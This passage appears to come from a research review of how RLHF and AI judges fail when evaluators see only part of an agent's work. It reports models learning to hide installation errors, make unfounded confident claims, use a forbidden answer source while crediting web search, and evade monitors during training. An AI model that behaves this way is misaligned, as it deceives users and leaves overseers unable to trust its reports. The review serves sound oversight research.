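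A policy, $\pi$, is the model's way of choosing actions. $J(\pi)$ is the average of $G$ over the trajectories the policy produces, and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ is the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$ over the same trajectories. The developer wants a high $J$, but training maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$.

The evaluator can be wrong about a trajectory in two directions. The overestimation error is $E^+ = \max(0, G_{\text{obs}} - G)$, and the underestimation error is $E^- = \max(0, G - G_{\text{obs}})$. Lang and colleagues use the averages of these errors, $\bar{E}^+$ and $\bar{E}^-$, to define two ways in which a policy can go wrong compared with a reference policy:

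- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy has a higher $\bar{E}^+$ and a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$. It looks better, and the evaluator overestimates it more.
- **Overjustification:** the policy has a lower $\bar{E}^-$ but also a lower $J$. It corrects the evaluator's pessimism at the expense of doing the job well.

Deceptive inflation doesn't require the model to intend anything. Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a PhD student who has an hour to meet an adviser. The student could explain the week's work in fifteen minutes and spend the rest of the hour planning, but instead goes through the work in detail for the whole hour. The adviser learns more about what the student did, but the two have no time left to decide what to do next.

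Their main theorem, Theorem 4.5, concerns cases where RLHF selects a policy that looks best but is not, and the truly best policy does not look best. If observations are deterministic, meaning that the same state always produces the same observation, the selected policy must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with the truly best policy. Different states may still produce identical observations, as they do in a coverage gap.

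The proof is short. For any trajectory, $E^+ - E^- = G_{\text{obs}} - G$, because at most one of the two errors is above zero. Averaging over trajectories gives

$$\bar{E}^+(\pi) - \bar{E}^-(\pi) = J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi).$$

Let $\hat{\pi}$ be the policy that RLHF selects and $\pi^*$ the truly best one. Subtracting this equation for $\pi^*$ from the equation for $\hat{\pi}$ and rearranging gives

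$$[\bar{E}^+(\hat{\pi}) - \bar{E}^+(\pi^*)] + [\bar{E}^-(\pi^*) - \bar{E}^-(\hat{\pi})] = [J_{\text{obs}}(\hat{\pi}) - J_{\text{obs}}(\pi^*)] + [J(\pi^*) - J(\hat{\pi})].$$

Both brackets on the right are positive, because $\hat{\pi}$ looks better than $\pi^*$ but $\pi^*$ is better. At least one bracket on the left must therefore be positive. If the first is positive, $\hat{\pi}$ shows deceptive inflation, and if the second is, it shows overjustification. The condition about observations is used earlier, to guarantee that RLHF learns $G_{\text{obs}}$.

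The theorem does not establish how often RLHF selects the wrong policy. A partial view can be harmless if the best policy also looks best to the evaluator, even when the evaluator overestimates that policy.

### A trusting evaluator and a hidden error

In Lang and colleagues' first example, an assistant installs a graphics driver and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics cards. Installing the driver is worth 1 point. Installing CUDA adds 10, and an attempt that fails subtracts 5. The assistant can also run the installation with its error messages hidden. A hidden failure subtracts a further $r$ points, because the user would rather know about it.

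If CUDA installs successfully, the log says so in either case. If the log mentions only the driver, the assistant may have stopped there, which is worth 1, or hidden a failure, which is worth $-4 - r$. Let $p_H$ be the probability that the evaluator gives to a hidden failure. The silent log then appears to be worth

$$p_H(-4 - r) + (1 - p_H)(1) = 1 - p_H(5 + r).$$

A visible failure is worth $-4$. Hiding errors matters only when the installation fails, so RLHF prefers hiding them to showing them when

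$$1 - p_H(5 + r) > -4, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p_H < \frac{5}{5 + r}.$$

With $r = 1$ the threshold is 5/6, so training favours hidden errors unless the evaluator is more than 83% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure. Even a fairly suspicious evaluator would be less sure than that. A suspicion of 10% would be enough only if the evaluator disliked hidden failures so much that $r = 45$.

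Here are the average values when $r = 1$, the installation succeeds half the time and the evaluator considers the two explanations of a silent log equally likely:

| What the assistant does after installing the driver | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Installs CUDA and shows any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs CUDA and hides any errors | 3 | 4.5 |

RLHF selects the last policy, which is a case of deceptive inflation. When the hidden installation fails, it is worth −5 but appears to be worth −2.

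Once the assistant has learned this policy, a silent log always means a hidden failure, so the evaluator's 50% estimate is out of date. Lang and colleagues show that $J_{\text{obs}}$ would equal $J$ if the evaluator knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly. The problem arises because training changes what the assistant does while the evaluator's belief stays the same.

A more suspicious evaluator can lead RLHF to select worse behavior, a problem called overjustification. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, so the assistant should stop after installing the driver, and the evaluator is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure. Stopping is worth 1, but the evaluator values it at −4.4. Trying to install CUDA with errors showing is worth −2.5, and the evaluator values it correctly. RLHF therefore selects an installation that fails nine times in ten, because the visible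 errors prove that the assistant is not hiding any.

### A sceptical evaluator and a needless log

The second example is closer to the case of a worker whose monitor misses real work. The assistant installs Python and may then install NumPy, a package for numerical calculation. By default, the NumPy installation reports errors but prints nothing when it succeeds. The assistant can instead turn on verbose logging, which reports success in a long log that the user would rather not read.

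After Python, a successful installation of NumPy adds 5 points, a failure subtracts 1, and verbose logging of a success subtracts $r$. If the log is silent about NumPy, the evaluator gives probability $p_D$ to a successful installation with default logging, and otherwise assumes that the assistant did not try. With $r = 1$ and a 50% chance of success, the values added after Python are:

| What the assistant does after installing Python | True value | Apparent value, $p_D = 0$ | Apparent value, $p_D = 0.1$ | Apparent value, $p_D = 0.9$ |
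|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Installs NumPy with default logging | 2 | −0.5 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Installs NumPy with verbose logging | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Setting $p_D = 0$ amounts to zero-scoring, because the evaluator treats every silent log as proof that the assistant did nothing. Quietly installing NumPy then scores worse than not trying, since the assistant gets no credit for successes and still loses points for failures. RLHF selects verbose logging when the evaluator zero-scores, and also when they think a silent log has only a 10% chance of meaning success. The assistant does the work but adds an unwanted log to get credit. A counsellor whose score depends on typing has the same reason to write needlessly long notes.

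The threshold is $p_D = (p(6 - r) - 1)/5$, where $p$ is the chance of success, and it equals 0.3 in this case. Above that threshold, RLHF selects a policy that stops after Python and gets credit for work it hasn't done.

RLHF never selects the default installation, which is the best policy, whatever the value of $p_D$. A successful default installation produces the same log as stopping, and a failed one produces a visible error, so the default installation always looks worse on average than stopping. Telling evaluators to be more trusting or more sceptical can therefore only replace one wrong policy with another.

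Lang and colleagues checked these thresholds by training policies on the choices of a simulated evaluator. The CUDA results matched the predictions exactly. The NumPy results matched except in four cases, where training selected verbose logging although the theory predicted stopping.

### Correcting for what the evaluator could not see

If the developer knows what the evaluator believes on seeing each log, the training software can take that into account. It then treats a choice as a judgement of what the evaluator thought had happened. Lang and colleagues tried this in four settings, all with $r = 1$:

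| Setting | Best policy | Standard RLHF selects | Corrected RLHF selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, $p = 0.5$, $p_H = 0.5$ | Install, show errors | Install, hide errors | Install, hide errors |
| CUDA, $p = 0.1$, $p_H = 0.9$ | Stop | Install, show errors | Stop |
| NumPy, $p = 0.5$, $p_D = 0.9$ | Default logging | Stop | Default logging |
| NumPy, $p = 0.5$, $p_D = 0.1$ | Default logging | Verbose logging | Default logging |

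The correction produced the best policy in three of the four settings, while standard RLHF never did. Lang and colleagues attribute the success in the second CUDA setting to luck, because the evaluator's choices did not contain enough information to guarantee it.

Theorem 5.2 describes what information is missing. Even with unlimited comparisons and a correct model of the evaluator's beliefs, the choices are consistent with any return function of the form

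$$\tilde{G} = G + G' + c, \qquad G' \in \ker B \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma.$$

The constant $c$ is harmless because it changes every trajectory's value by the same amount. The remaining term, $G'$, can be any change that averages to zero under the evaluator's belief for every possible observation ($\ker B$) and that can be produced by changing the rewards for individual states ($\operatorname{im} \Gamma$). Lang and colleagues call the set of such changes the ambiguity.

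In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant hid its errors. Suppose the evaluator considers success with hidden errors and success with visible errors equally likely, and each is actually worth 10 points. The evaluator would make the same choices if the first were worth 110 and the second −90, because the average would still be 10. Software that learned those values would train the assistant to hide errors, even with a perfect model of the evaluator.

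The NumPy example has no such ambiguity. Comparisons between unambiguous logs show that stopping adds 0 points. When $p_D = 0.1$, the evaluator's choices show that a silent log appears to be worth 0.5. If $x$ is the value of a silent success, then $0.1x + 0.9 \times 0 = 0.5$, so $x = 5$, which is correct. But if the evaluator zero-scores, $p_D = 0$ and the equation becomes $0 = 0$. Their choices then contain no information about $x$, so no learning method could recover it from them.

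Lang and colleagues prove that, when there is no ambiguity, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values. For example, if the developer assumed $p_D = 0.12$ instead of 0.1, the estimate of $x$ would be about 4.2. The size of error in the beliefs that can be tolerated depends on the case, and it is small when the evaluator almost never credits silence.

These results come from worlds with only a handful of states. The evaluator is a formula, and the correction uses its beliefs exactly as the researchers set them. Real evaluators don't calculate average values over every possible trajectory, and their beliefs differ from person to person. The correction also requires the training software to have a record of the states the evaluator couldn't see. If nobody recorded whether the assistant hid its errors, knowing what the evaluator believed would not help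 distinguish the trajectories.

Lang and colleagues mention other approaches, such as combining many cheap evaluations of partial records with a few expensive evaluations of complete records, or letting the evaluator question the model about what it did.

### Beliefs about features

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replace beliefs about whole trajectories with beliefs about features, which are closer to how people think. They assume that an evaluator judges work by features, such as whether the agent ran the tests, and has a belief about how strongly each one is present. In an early experiment they cite, people watching videos of a simulated robot hand sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball it was supposed to grasp. If the developer knew that these people believed the hand had grasped the ball, the developer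 could treat their approval as correct feedback about grasping.

For the billing agent, the two features might be editing the code and running the tests. Suppose the evaluator assumes that any agent that edits the code also runs the tests. The evaluator then sees every edit as the pair $(1, 1)$, and the developer can't tell from a score of 5 how much each part is worth. The developer could add one demonstration in which the agent clearly edits the code and skips the tests, which the evaluator sees as $(1, 0)$ and scores 3. The edit is therefore worth 3 and the tests are worth 2. If the training software has the test server's records, it can now give 3 instead of 5 to every agent that skipped the tests, even though the evaluator couldn't identify those agents.

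Lang and Forré call a model of the evaluator's beliefs complete when feedback leaves no ambiguity of this kind. They prove that a model is complete if the true features of every possible trajectory can be written as a weighted sum of the evaluator's beliefs about the observations. The evaluator can be wrong about many trajectories, as in this example, as long as the beliefs vary enough to separate the features.

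A developer will rarely know exactly which features an evaluator uses. Lang and Forré prove that a broader model of the evaluator can replace the true one if it is complete and can represent every set of values and feedback that the true one allows. They suggest, but have not tested, building this broader model from the internal representations of a large AI model, which may already contain most of the concepts people use.

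### Tests on trained language models

Experiments with language models give some idea of how strong these incentives are in practice. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, two small models from Meta, before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. It counted how often the models made an explicitly positive claim when the truth was negative or unknown:

| The truth | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
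|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Negative | 11.8% | 67.9% |

A user who is pleased with a confident answer may be unable to check it at the time. The first row matters most for a monitor that should report "unknown", because training the models on user satisfaction made them much less likely to leave a question open.

Partial observation may not be the only cause. *RLHS* (2025), which proposes a training method based on simulated hindsight, distinguishes a missing record from a bad prediction. An evaluator could see the whole conversation and still misjudge how the advice will turn out. A more complete log would not fix that, but waiting for the outcome might.

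In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three small open models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, an opportunity closer to the one in the CUDA example. The models had to answer questions by searching for information, but they also had access to a forbidden source that contained the correct answers. Training rewarded success at the task without penalising use of the source.

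Before this training, the models used the forbidden source less than 1% of the time. Afterwards they used it at least 99.7% of the time, and the share of questions they answered correctly without it fell from 16–33% to zero. In 5% to 15% of cases, the trained models also presented the answer as coming from an ordinary web search.

An incentive to hide something evidently does not determine what a model will learn in every setting. Li and colleagues trained three models on a role-playing task in which the models could conceal a mistake or a bad motive from a user. Training on a reward model's scores reduced the largest model's rate of deception from 69% to 31%, and raised the rate slightly in only one of the three. These figures do not support the paper's claim that training pushed deception to nearly 100% in all its tasks.

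Li and colleagues argue that modelling the evaluator's beliefs is impractical for open-ended tasks, because somebody has to specify the possible beliefs in advance. They instead train a second model to find deception in the full trajectory, and check its accusations before penalising the first model. Use of the forbidden source fell to zero, which is encouraging, but the method depends on giving the monitor a complete record, so it does not solve the problem for monitors that cannot have one.

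For comparison, Li and colleagues also trained three models with a monitor that stayed the same throughout training. It read the trajectories and penalised deception that it detected, but two of the models still ended up using the forbidden source almost every time, and the third did so 37% of the time. In some runs, violations fell at first and then rose sharply. Li and colleagues explain that a model tries many ways of wording its output, and training reinforces any that the monitor fails to catch. A monitor can therefore be likely to catch deception when training begins and much less likely to by the end, so a developer who tested it only at the start would be too confident that nothing was wrong when it later flagged nothing.

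## What AI judges miss when they grade AI agents

Several experiments in 2026 measured how often AI judges make mistakes when they can read only part of what an agent did. A judge can miss a faulty run or raise a false alarm by flagging a correct one. Neither error rate is very useful without the other. For example, one small model Mohammadi tested caught 99% of faulty runs but also flagged all 100 correct ones.

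### Reading only the final answer

Mohammadi built a simulated customer-support desk where an agent handles refund requests. The agent must verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy for the item and confirm the customer is eligible. It then either refunds exactly the authorised amount or passes the case to a person, and finally writes a reply.

A script that always follows this procedure produced the correct runs. To make a faulty run, Mohammadi changed one step of a correct run and replayed it. This gave 300 faulty runs, 50 of each of six kinds, and nobody had to judge which runs were faulty.

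Four of the six kinds of fault leave the agent's reply unchanged. In these, the agent looks up the order a second time instead of reading the policy, requests the policy for an item that doesn't exist, skips the eligibility check, or refunds too much. In the other two, which change the reply, the agent either stops early and sends a holding message or adds a false promise.

The same model, with 14 billion parameters, graded the runs in two ways:

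| | Judge reads only the request and reply | Judge reads every step |
|---|---|---|
| Caught, of 200 faults that leave the reply unchanged | 109 | 200 |
| Caught, of 50 early stops | 50 | 48 |
| Caught, of 50 false promises | 25 | 9 |
| False alarms, of 100 correct runs | 33 | 0 |

The first judge's instructions included the sentence "Not being able to see the steps is not evidence of a failure" and a rule against reporting a fault just because it couldn't verify a step. The judge still flagged a third of the correct runs. If 5% of an agent's runs were faulty, about nine in ten of this judge's flags would be false alarms.

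The 109 faults the judge caught in the first row are not evidence of skill either, because in each case it read the same text as it would have read for the correct run. For 151 of the faulty runs, Mohammadi could compare the judge's response with its response to the original correct run, and the verdict, confidence and explanation were the same every time. The judge flagged some types of reply more often than others. For example, it flagged 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds, so it also flagged most of the faulty runs that Mohammadi had made from such refunds.

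To remove this effect, Mohammadi subtracts the share of correct originals that a judge flags from the share of faulty versions it flags. For the four kinds of fault that don't affect the reply, the result is 0 for the first judge and 1, the maximum, for the judge that reads every step.

An easy and obvious remedy for zero-scoring is to tell the judge not to hold unseen steps against the agent. The first judge had this instruction, and Mohammadi did not test it without one, so the instruction may have prevented some false alarms. It is also unclear how many of the 33 false alarms came from zero-scoring. The judge never saw any steps, yet it raised no false alarms on 50 of the correct runs that ended with the agent passing the case to a person, so something in the replies probably affected its verdicts too.

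Because these faulty and correct runs look identical to the judge, an instruction can only make it flag more of both or fewer of both. Updating the program that runs the model had a similar effect. When Mohammadi repeated the test on a newer version, the judge flagged 23 correct runs instead of 33, but its catch rate for one kind of fault fell by 54 percentage points. It was still no better at telling faulty runs from correct ones.

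Instructions matter more when the judge can see the evidence. In a follow-up test, Mohammadi gave the judge every step but told it to grade only the reply. It caught 138 of the 200 faults that leave the reply unchanged, without flagging any of the correct originals. When told to check each step, it caught all 200.

Even with the full record, the judge rarely checked the reply against it. It caught nine of the 50 false promises, and eight of those nine contained the same sentence about a voucher. In one reply, the agent claimed to have cancelled a subscription that appears nowhere in the record. The judge went through all six steps, found them in order and passed the run with 92% confidence. A majority vote of three verdicts tripled the time without improving the results.

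The faults in Mohammadi's study may not be typical of real agents. When the 14-billion-parameter model handled 60 support requests itself, a rule-based checker found 13 failures, all cases where the model stopped too early. The judge that read only the reply caught 11 of these, and the judge that read every step caught six. The reply-only judge also flagged 18 of the 47 runs that the checker had passed, while the judge that read every step flagged four. Some of those runs may have had real faults, because the checker cannot detect false promises or a wrong choice of tool.

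### What a screenshot leaves out

Many AI judges rely on screenshots to grade agents that operate desktop applications. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared such a judge with programs that check the application's own data, such as the contents of a spreadsheet file. The AI judge read the agent's reasoning and actions to find the relevant steps, then graded each item on a checklist from the screenshots of those steps. It could also ask for more screenshots.

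People graded the same 120 completed tasks as the checking programs and the AI judge. The programs agreed with the human grades on 113 tasks, and the judge agreed on 95. On individual checklist items, the programs agreed 97.3% of the time and the judge agreed 92.2% of the time. Wei and colleagues report only how often the grades agreed, so these figures do not show whether the AI judge was usually too lenient or too strict.

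In one task, an agent had to type "alpha" and "beta" into two neighbouring cells of a spreadsheet, but typed both words into the first cell. The result looks almost right on screen, but a program that reads the file finds the mistake immediately.

The comparison somewhat favours the programs. Wei and colleagues left out 17 tasks with requirements that a program could not reliably check, such as whether an arrow in a diagram visibly joins two boxes. A judge with screenshots might have done better on those. The programs had also been repaired, which raised their agreement with people from 85.2% to 94.1%.

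Wei and colleagues found the faults in the checking programs by comparing their results with an AI judge's. In one case, an agent had correctly tagged three photos in the image editor darktable. The checking program had direct access to darktable's data but looked for the tags in the wrong database, so its query failed and it recorded four completed items as failures. The AI judge passed all four.

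*Screenshots Are Not State* (Abrich, 2026) presents a proposition about what a judge can learn from a single screenshot. Abrich heads a company that sells software for checking agents' work, but the argument does not depend on that software.

Take an agent that has to update two tabs of a patient's record. The last screenshot shows the first tab, correctly filled in, and contains no clue about the second. Of 100 runs that end on this screen, 30 left the second tab unfinished. A judge that passes 80% of these screenshots will pass, on average, 24 of the failed runs and 56 of the successful ones. Failures make up 30% of the runs it passes, exactly as they did before it looked. In general,

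$$\Pr(\text{pass and failed} \mid \text{screen}) = \Pr(\text{pass} \mid \text{screen}) \times \Pr(\text{failed} \mid \text{screen}).$$

This judge can avoid passing failed runs only by passing no runs. To do better, it has to open the second tab or get the information elsewhere. This is the same-record limit expressed in probabilities, so it holds only if the screen gives no clue about whether the run failed.

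Abrich tested a small visual model on 120 desktop runs, 57 of which had failed without the agent reporting it. Judging each run from one screenshot, the model flagged 20 of the 57 failures (35%) and 24 of the 63 successful runs (38%), so its flags did not help distinguish failures from successes. The test doesn't show how often screenshots lack the deciding fact, because a stronger model might have found clues that this one overlooked.

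Abrich gave the model the first screenshot as well as the last, so it could compare the screen before and after. The model was trained on six applications and tested on 160 runs in four others. It caught 52% of the failures and wrongly flagged 7% of the successful runs. Abrich attributes most of the misses to errors in files, mail folders and settings that the screenshots did not show.

False alarms also add up when a judge checks a screenshot after every step. If the judge has a 5% chance of wrongly stopping a run at each step, and the errors are independent, its chance of wrongly stopping a 25-step run is $1 - 0.95^{25}$, or 72%. In Abrich's test, a judge that checked every step stopped all 63 successful runs. Abrich therefore checks only the steps that change something, such as saving a record. With three such steps and the same error rate, the chance of a false stop falls to 14%.

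### When every step looks routine

*Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) gives an invented example of a harm that a complete trajectory would not reveal. A user asks an agent to send a slide deck to a mailing group. The agent sends the right deck to the right group, and the trajectory looks like a routine internal email. But one member of the group has an address outside the company, which the judge would discover only by looking up the group's members.

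Setia and colleagues tested how often this kind of thing happens with two judges that used the same model and the same definition of harm. One read the trajectory. The other could not read it, but had tools for inspecting the files, settings and other data that the agent left behind, which together make up the final state. The table shows how many harmful runs each judge caught, and how many at least one of them caught:

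| Test set | Harmful runs | Trajectory judge | State judge | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File-system tasks | 44 | 30 (68%) | 39 (89%) | 41 (93%) |
| Browser tasks | 22 | 5 (23%) | 21 (95%) | 21 (95%) |
| OS-Harm, a set of desktop tasks | 61 | 41 (67%) | 39 (64%) | 47 (77%) |

A separate program with administrator access determined which runs in the first two sets were harmful. People labelled the OS-Harm runs from the trajectories, which may have favoured the judge that read the same material.

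On 86 harmless OS-Harm runs, the state judge raised 14 false alarms and the trajectory judge raised six. Counting a run as flagged if either judge flagged it produced 15. Neither judge raised a false alarm on the browser tasks, but the state judge gave no verdict on 26 of the 53 harmless runs there.

Each judge missed harms that the other caught. In one browser task, the agent replaced the user's payment card with a decoy. The trajectory recorded that the agent had written a card but didn't make clear that it had replaced one. The state judge found the substitution. It did worse when the harm was following a bad instruction and the computer looked the same afterwards. It also missed a deleted file because it couldn't tell a deleted file from one that had never existed, although the trajectory contained the command that deleted it.

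The file-system tasks came with fixed checking programs, which caught only eight of the 44 harms. Each program checked for one particular way of causing the harm, such as copying a stolen file to a certain folder, and Setia and colleagues had deliberately varied the folder, file name or method in most of the tasks. The result therefore doesn't show how often such programs fail in ordinary use, but it does show that a program with direct access to the state can still miss harms if it checks only one place.

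When Setia and colleagues gave one judge both the trajectory and the tools, it used the tools much less than a judge that had no trajectory. On the OS-Harm runs, it checked the computer 7.4 times on average, compared with 18.5 for the other judge. Both had the same model and the same allowance for checks, so having the trajectory apparently made the judge check less.

The combined judge caught 102 of the 127 harms in the three sets, while the two separate judges together caught 109 with about the same number of false alarms. By Setia and colleagues' own counts, the combined judge missed 24 harms and the state judge alone missed 28, although they claim that the combined judge missed more. Separate judges are useful because together they catch more harms, but they also cost more. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, inspecting the state alone cost about $0.51 per run, and the combined judge cost $0.27.

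### Records written by the agent being judged

An agent writes part of the trajectory that the judge grades, including its reasoning, its description of the screen and its announcement that it has finished. The judge may treat these statements as facts.

Setia and colleagues tested whether the wording of the record affects the verdict. They kept the agent's harmful command and its result identical across runs, but changed the user's request so that the agent would write more or less about what it had done. The extra words made no clear difference: the trajectory judge caught the harm in three of six runs when the agent gave a minimal report, and in four of six when the agent also stated that it had complied with the request.

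A claim of permission may have mattered more. When the user's request also described the action as authorised, the trajectory judge caught the harm in only one of six runs. That could be chance with so few runs, but across the file-system and browser tasks, the judge's explanations for 27 of its 31 misses described the action as authorised, instructed or routine. The state judge, which read none of this text, caught the harm every time.

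The test did not cover outright lies, because the agent refused when Setia and colleagues tried to get it to confirm a deletion that had never happened.

False statements can also be honest mistakes, especially when the agent is weak. In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) used human grades to check the accuracy of two judges, one that read only screenshots and one that also read the agent's account of its actions. For a capable agent, adding the account raised the judge's accuracy from 83.7% to 84.7%. For a weaker agent, it lowered accuracy from 86.7% to 85.3%, which Cui and colleagues attribute to false statements in that agent's reasoning. Each change amounts to about four or five runs out of 361, so the evidence is thin.

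One paper's judge reads a summary, written by another model, that keeps what the agent saw and did but leaves out what it planned. This removes a lot of speculation but not every error, because the agent may have described the screen wrongly.

### How a judge can look for evidence

A judge can avoid depending on the agent's account by checking the result itself. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, describe a system that does this after an agent has finished a task on a phone or desktop computer. For a request to save a note, it works as follows:

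1. The judge explores the device to find the notes application, its folders and the structure of its database.
2. It turns the request into a checklist. The note must contain the right text, and the application must have saved it. A folder that the judge found in the first step is only a place to look. The judge must not require the note to be there, because the user never asked for that.
3. It chooses a check, reads the result and decides what to check next. A screenshot may show the right text but leave open whether the application saved it, so the judge then queries the database.
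4. The surrounding software logs each check and labels the evidence. A database entry is an observation, while the agent's message that it has finished is only a claim. A claim can suggest where to look, but it cannot satisfy an item on the checklist. The software also rejects any finding that cites a check the judge never ran.
5. Fixed rules mark each item as met, unmet or unknown. One observation of stored data is enough for "met". "Unmet" requires two separate checks that contradict the requirement. Everything else is unknown.
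6. The run passes if every mandatory item is met and fails if any is unmet. Otherwise, the judge abstains.

The rules in the fifth step protect against zero-scoring. A failed search for a file counts only as weak evidence, because the file may be somewhere else. The judge could not mark an item as unmet because of a single failed query, like the one in darktable.

Before the agent starts a phone task, the software also records what the applications have stored. The judge can then tell whether the agent deleted a file or the file was never there, which Setia and colleagues' state judge could not do.

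When the judge cannot inspect the device and has only a recording of the run, it searches the recording up to three times for evidence of both success and failure. If the result is still unclear, the system uses a quick verdict it made before the search. This happened in 23% of runs on WebArena, a set of web tasks. The individual items stay marked as unknown, but anyone who reads only the final verdict will see an ordinary pass or fail.

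### What the extra evidence is worth

Sun and colleagues compared their system with a judge that graded each run in a single pass from the material it received. Both used Gemini 3 Flash. Each test set's checking program determined whether the agent had succeeded.

| Test set | Judge | Successful runs not passed | Failed runs passed | Runs with a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone) | Single pass | 30.3% | 15.4% | 100% |
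| | Fetches evidence | 12.1% | 7.7% | 82% |
| OSWorld (desktop) | Single pass | 25.0% | 27.9% | 100% |
| | Fetches evidence | 28.7% | 13.9% | 78% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | Single pass | 40.0% | 24.8% | 100% |
| | Fetches evidence | 40.0% | 5.4% | 70% |

The judge that fetched evidence passed far fewer failed runs than the single-pass judge on all three sets. Whether it was also fairer to successful agents depends on how one treats its abstentions. Counting them as failures to pass, it passed many more successful runs than the single-pass judge on AndroidWorld, despite abstaining on 18% of all runs there, but did no better on the other two sets.

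Part of the gain came from exploring the application before writing any checks. Sun and colleagues also tested a system that wrote a checking program for each task without this step. On ScienceBoard, that system passed 21.7% of failed runs, four times as many as the judge that explored first. Some of the system's programs looked for data in the wrong place.

The advantage was smaller when every judge had only a recording. On WebArena, Sun and colleagues' system was right 82.7% of the time, compared with 81.3% for the best alternative.

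Using a stronger model helped the judge that chose what to inspect more than it helped two judges that followed a more rigid procedure. On a set of difficult recordings, replacing Gemini 3 Flash with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised that judge's accuracy from 70.4% to 73.1%. The accuracy of the two more rigid judges barely changed, going from 63.4% to 62.7% for one and from 65.7% to 66.1% for the other.

Cui and colleagues built a judge that starts with the evidence that takes the least work to check. It reads the final screenshot and the summary of the agent's actions, and stops if those are enough to decide. If not, it looks at earlier screenshots. As a last resort, it runs commands on the computer or operates the applications itself. For example, it can open a shop's order page to check whether an agent bought a book.

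They compared it with several simpler judges on 361 desktop tasks, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 for every judge and human verdicts as the standard:

| What the judge can read | Successful runs rejected | Accepted runs that had failed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final screenshot | 27.2% | 14.3% | 73.8% |
| Final screenshot and all actions | 22.8% | 8.4% | 79.8% |
| Last 15 screenshots | 11.8% | 12.9% | 83.7% |
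| Summary, any screenshot and the live computer | 4.8% | 6.0% | 92.9% |

The judges also differed in their instructions, so the evidence may not explain the whole improvement. A more direct test is to take tools away from the same judge. When it could not interact with the computer, its accuracy fell from 83.1% to 78.5%, measured this time against the test set's own checking programs.

Those checking programs are imperfect. The full judge agreed with them 83.1% of the time but with people 92.9% of the time, a gap Cui and colleagues attribute to the programs rejecting some successful runs. Sun and colleagues' main comparison also relies on checking programs, so some of the errors in it may come from the programs.

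Fetching evidence takes work. Cui and colleagues' judge needed an average of 17.4 steps to check a task that had taken the agent 28.5. It looked at 11.9 screenshots per run, slightly fewer than the judge that read the last 15, but wrote about 50% more text. The extra work may be worthwhile for training. Training a small agent on the judge's verdicts raised the agent's success rate from 22.4% to 34.3%, compared with 30.5% using the best alternative judge.

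Their judge always answers yes or no, with low, medium or high confidence, even if it has nothing left to check. Abrich's software instead hands a run to a person when it cannot verify the result. In 52 runs of health-care office work, this cut the number of failures that went through unnoticed from 32 to one. But the software handed over 45 of the 52 runs, including 17 that the agent had completed correctly. Only six successful runs went through without a person's help, compared with 20 when nothing checked the agent.

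Sometimes a much simpler change than adding checking software would be enough. In an earlier version of the paper, Abrich reported that agents without the software often created duplicate records after a crash, in 21 of 32 runs, and that the software prevented all of them. But those agents could see only buttons, form fields and links, so they often couldn't tell that they had already saved a record. Abrich repeated the test with the page text visible to every agent, found no duplicates in 32 runs with or without the software, and withdrew the original claim. Several other conditions also changed, so the page text may not be the whole explanation.

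### What full access would still leave out

Giving a judge access to nearly everything may not close its coverage gap. In Sun and colleagues' phone test, the judge had full administrator access to a simulated phone and could read any data that the official checking program could. It still abstained on 18% of runs, and about 5% of its other verdicts were wrong.

The final state keeps only some of the history. An agent that skips the eligibility check and refunds the right amount leaves the same refund as an agent that followed the procedure. In 175 of Mohammadi's 300 faulty runs, the agent still reached the correct refund or passed the case on correctly. A judge that checked only that outcome would miss all 175, however accurately it read the database. A judge that checked only the final state would also miss a file that the agent changed and later restored. A judge can assess how an agent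 worked only if someone records the steps as they happen.

A judge that checks the final state may also do so before the agent's actions have taken full effect. In one of Setia and colleagues' tests, an agent installed a program to log the user's keystrokes, but the program had not yet taken effect when the state judge inspected the computer. Abrich describes a similar problem with records that a server saves only after the judge has read the screen. Waiting before the check would help, but the necessary delay is unknown.

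Outside a test, much of the evidence is private. A judge can have administrator access to a simulated phone because no real person's messages are on it. A real employer would have good reason not to let a judge search every inbox, and the judge may have no access to another company's server. Access varies even in simulation. Cui and colleagues removed their judge's command-line tools for phone tasks because phones don't normally offer them. A judge can also disturb what it inspects. Reading the clipboard changes the screen, so Sun and colleagues' system does that last.

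Some evidence isn't on the computer. A shop's order page can show that an agent bought a book, but not whether the right book arrived. In 12 tasks involving patients' records, Abrich's software could confirm that an agent had written a note or saved an order. It could not check whether the medical decision was right, so it left all 12 unverified. This was sensible, since 11 of them had failed.

Finally, a judge may have more evidence than it can read. Some of the judges in Cui and colleagues' comparison looked at only the last 15 screenshots of runs that could last 50 steps, because the model could not take in more. Selecting what to read helps, but a judge that selects badly can still miss important evidence. In one browser task, Setia and colleagues' combined judge had every tool it needed to inspect the computer, but it read the trajectory and reported no harm. The judge with the same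 tools and no trajectory had found the harm.

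## Monitors that can answer "unknown"

Since the 1980s, some robots have used maps that can leave a place marked as unknown. In 1985, Hans Moravec and Alberto Elfes of Carnegie Mellon University described how a robot could map a room with sonar, which sends out pulses of sound and times the echoes. Their method divides the floor into a grid of small squares. In the occupancy grid, a version Elfes developed a few years later, each square holds the probability that something occupies it.

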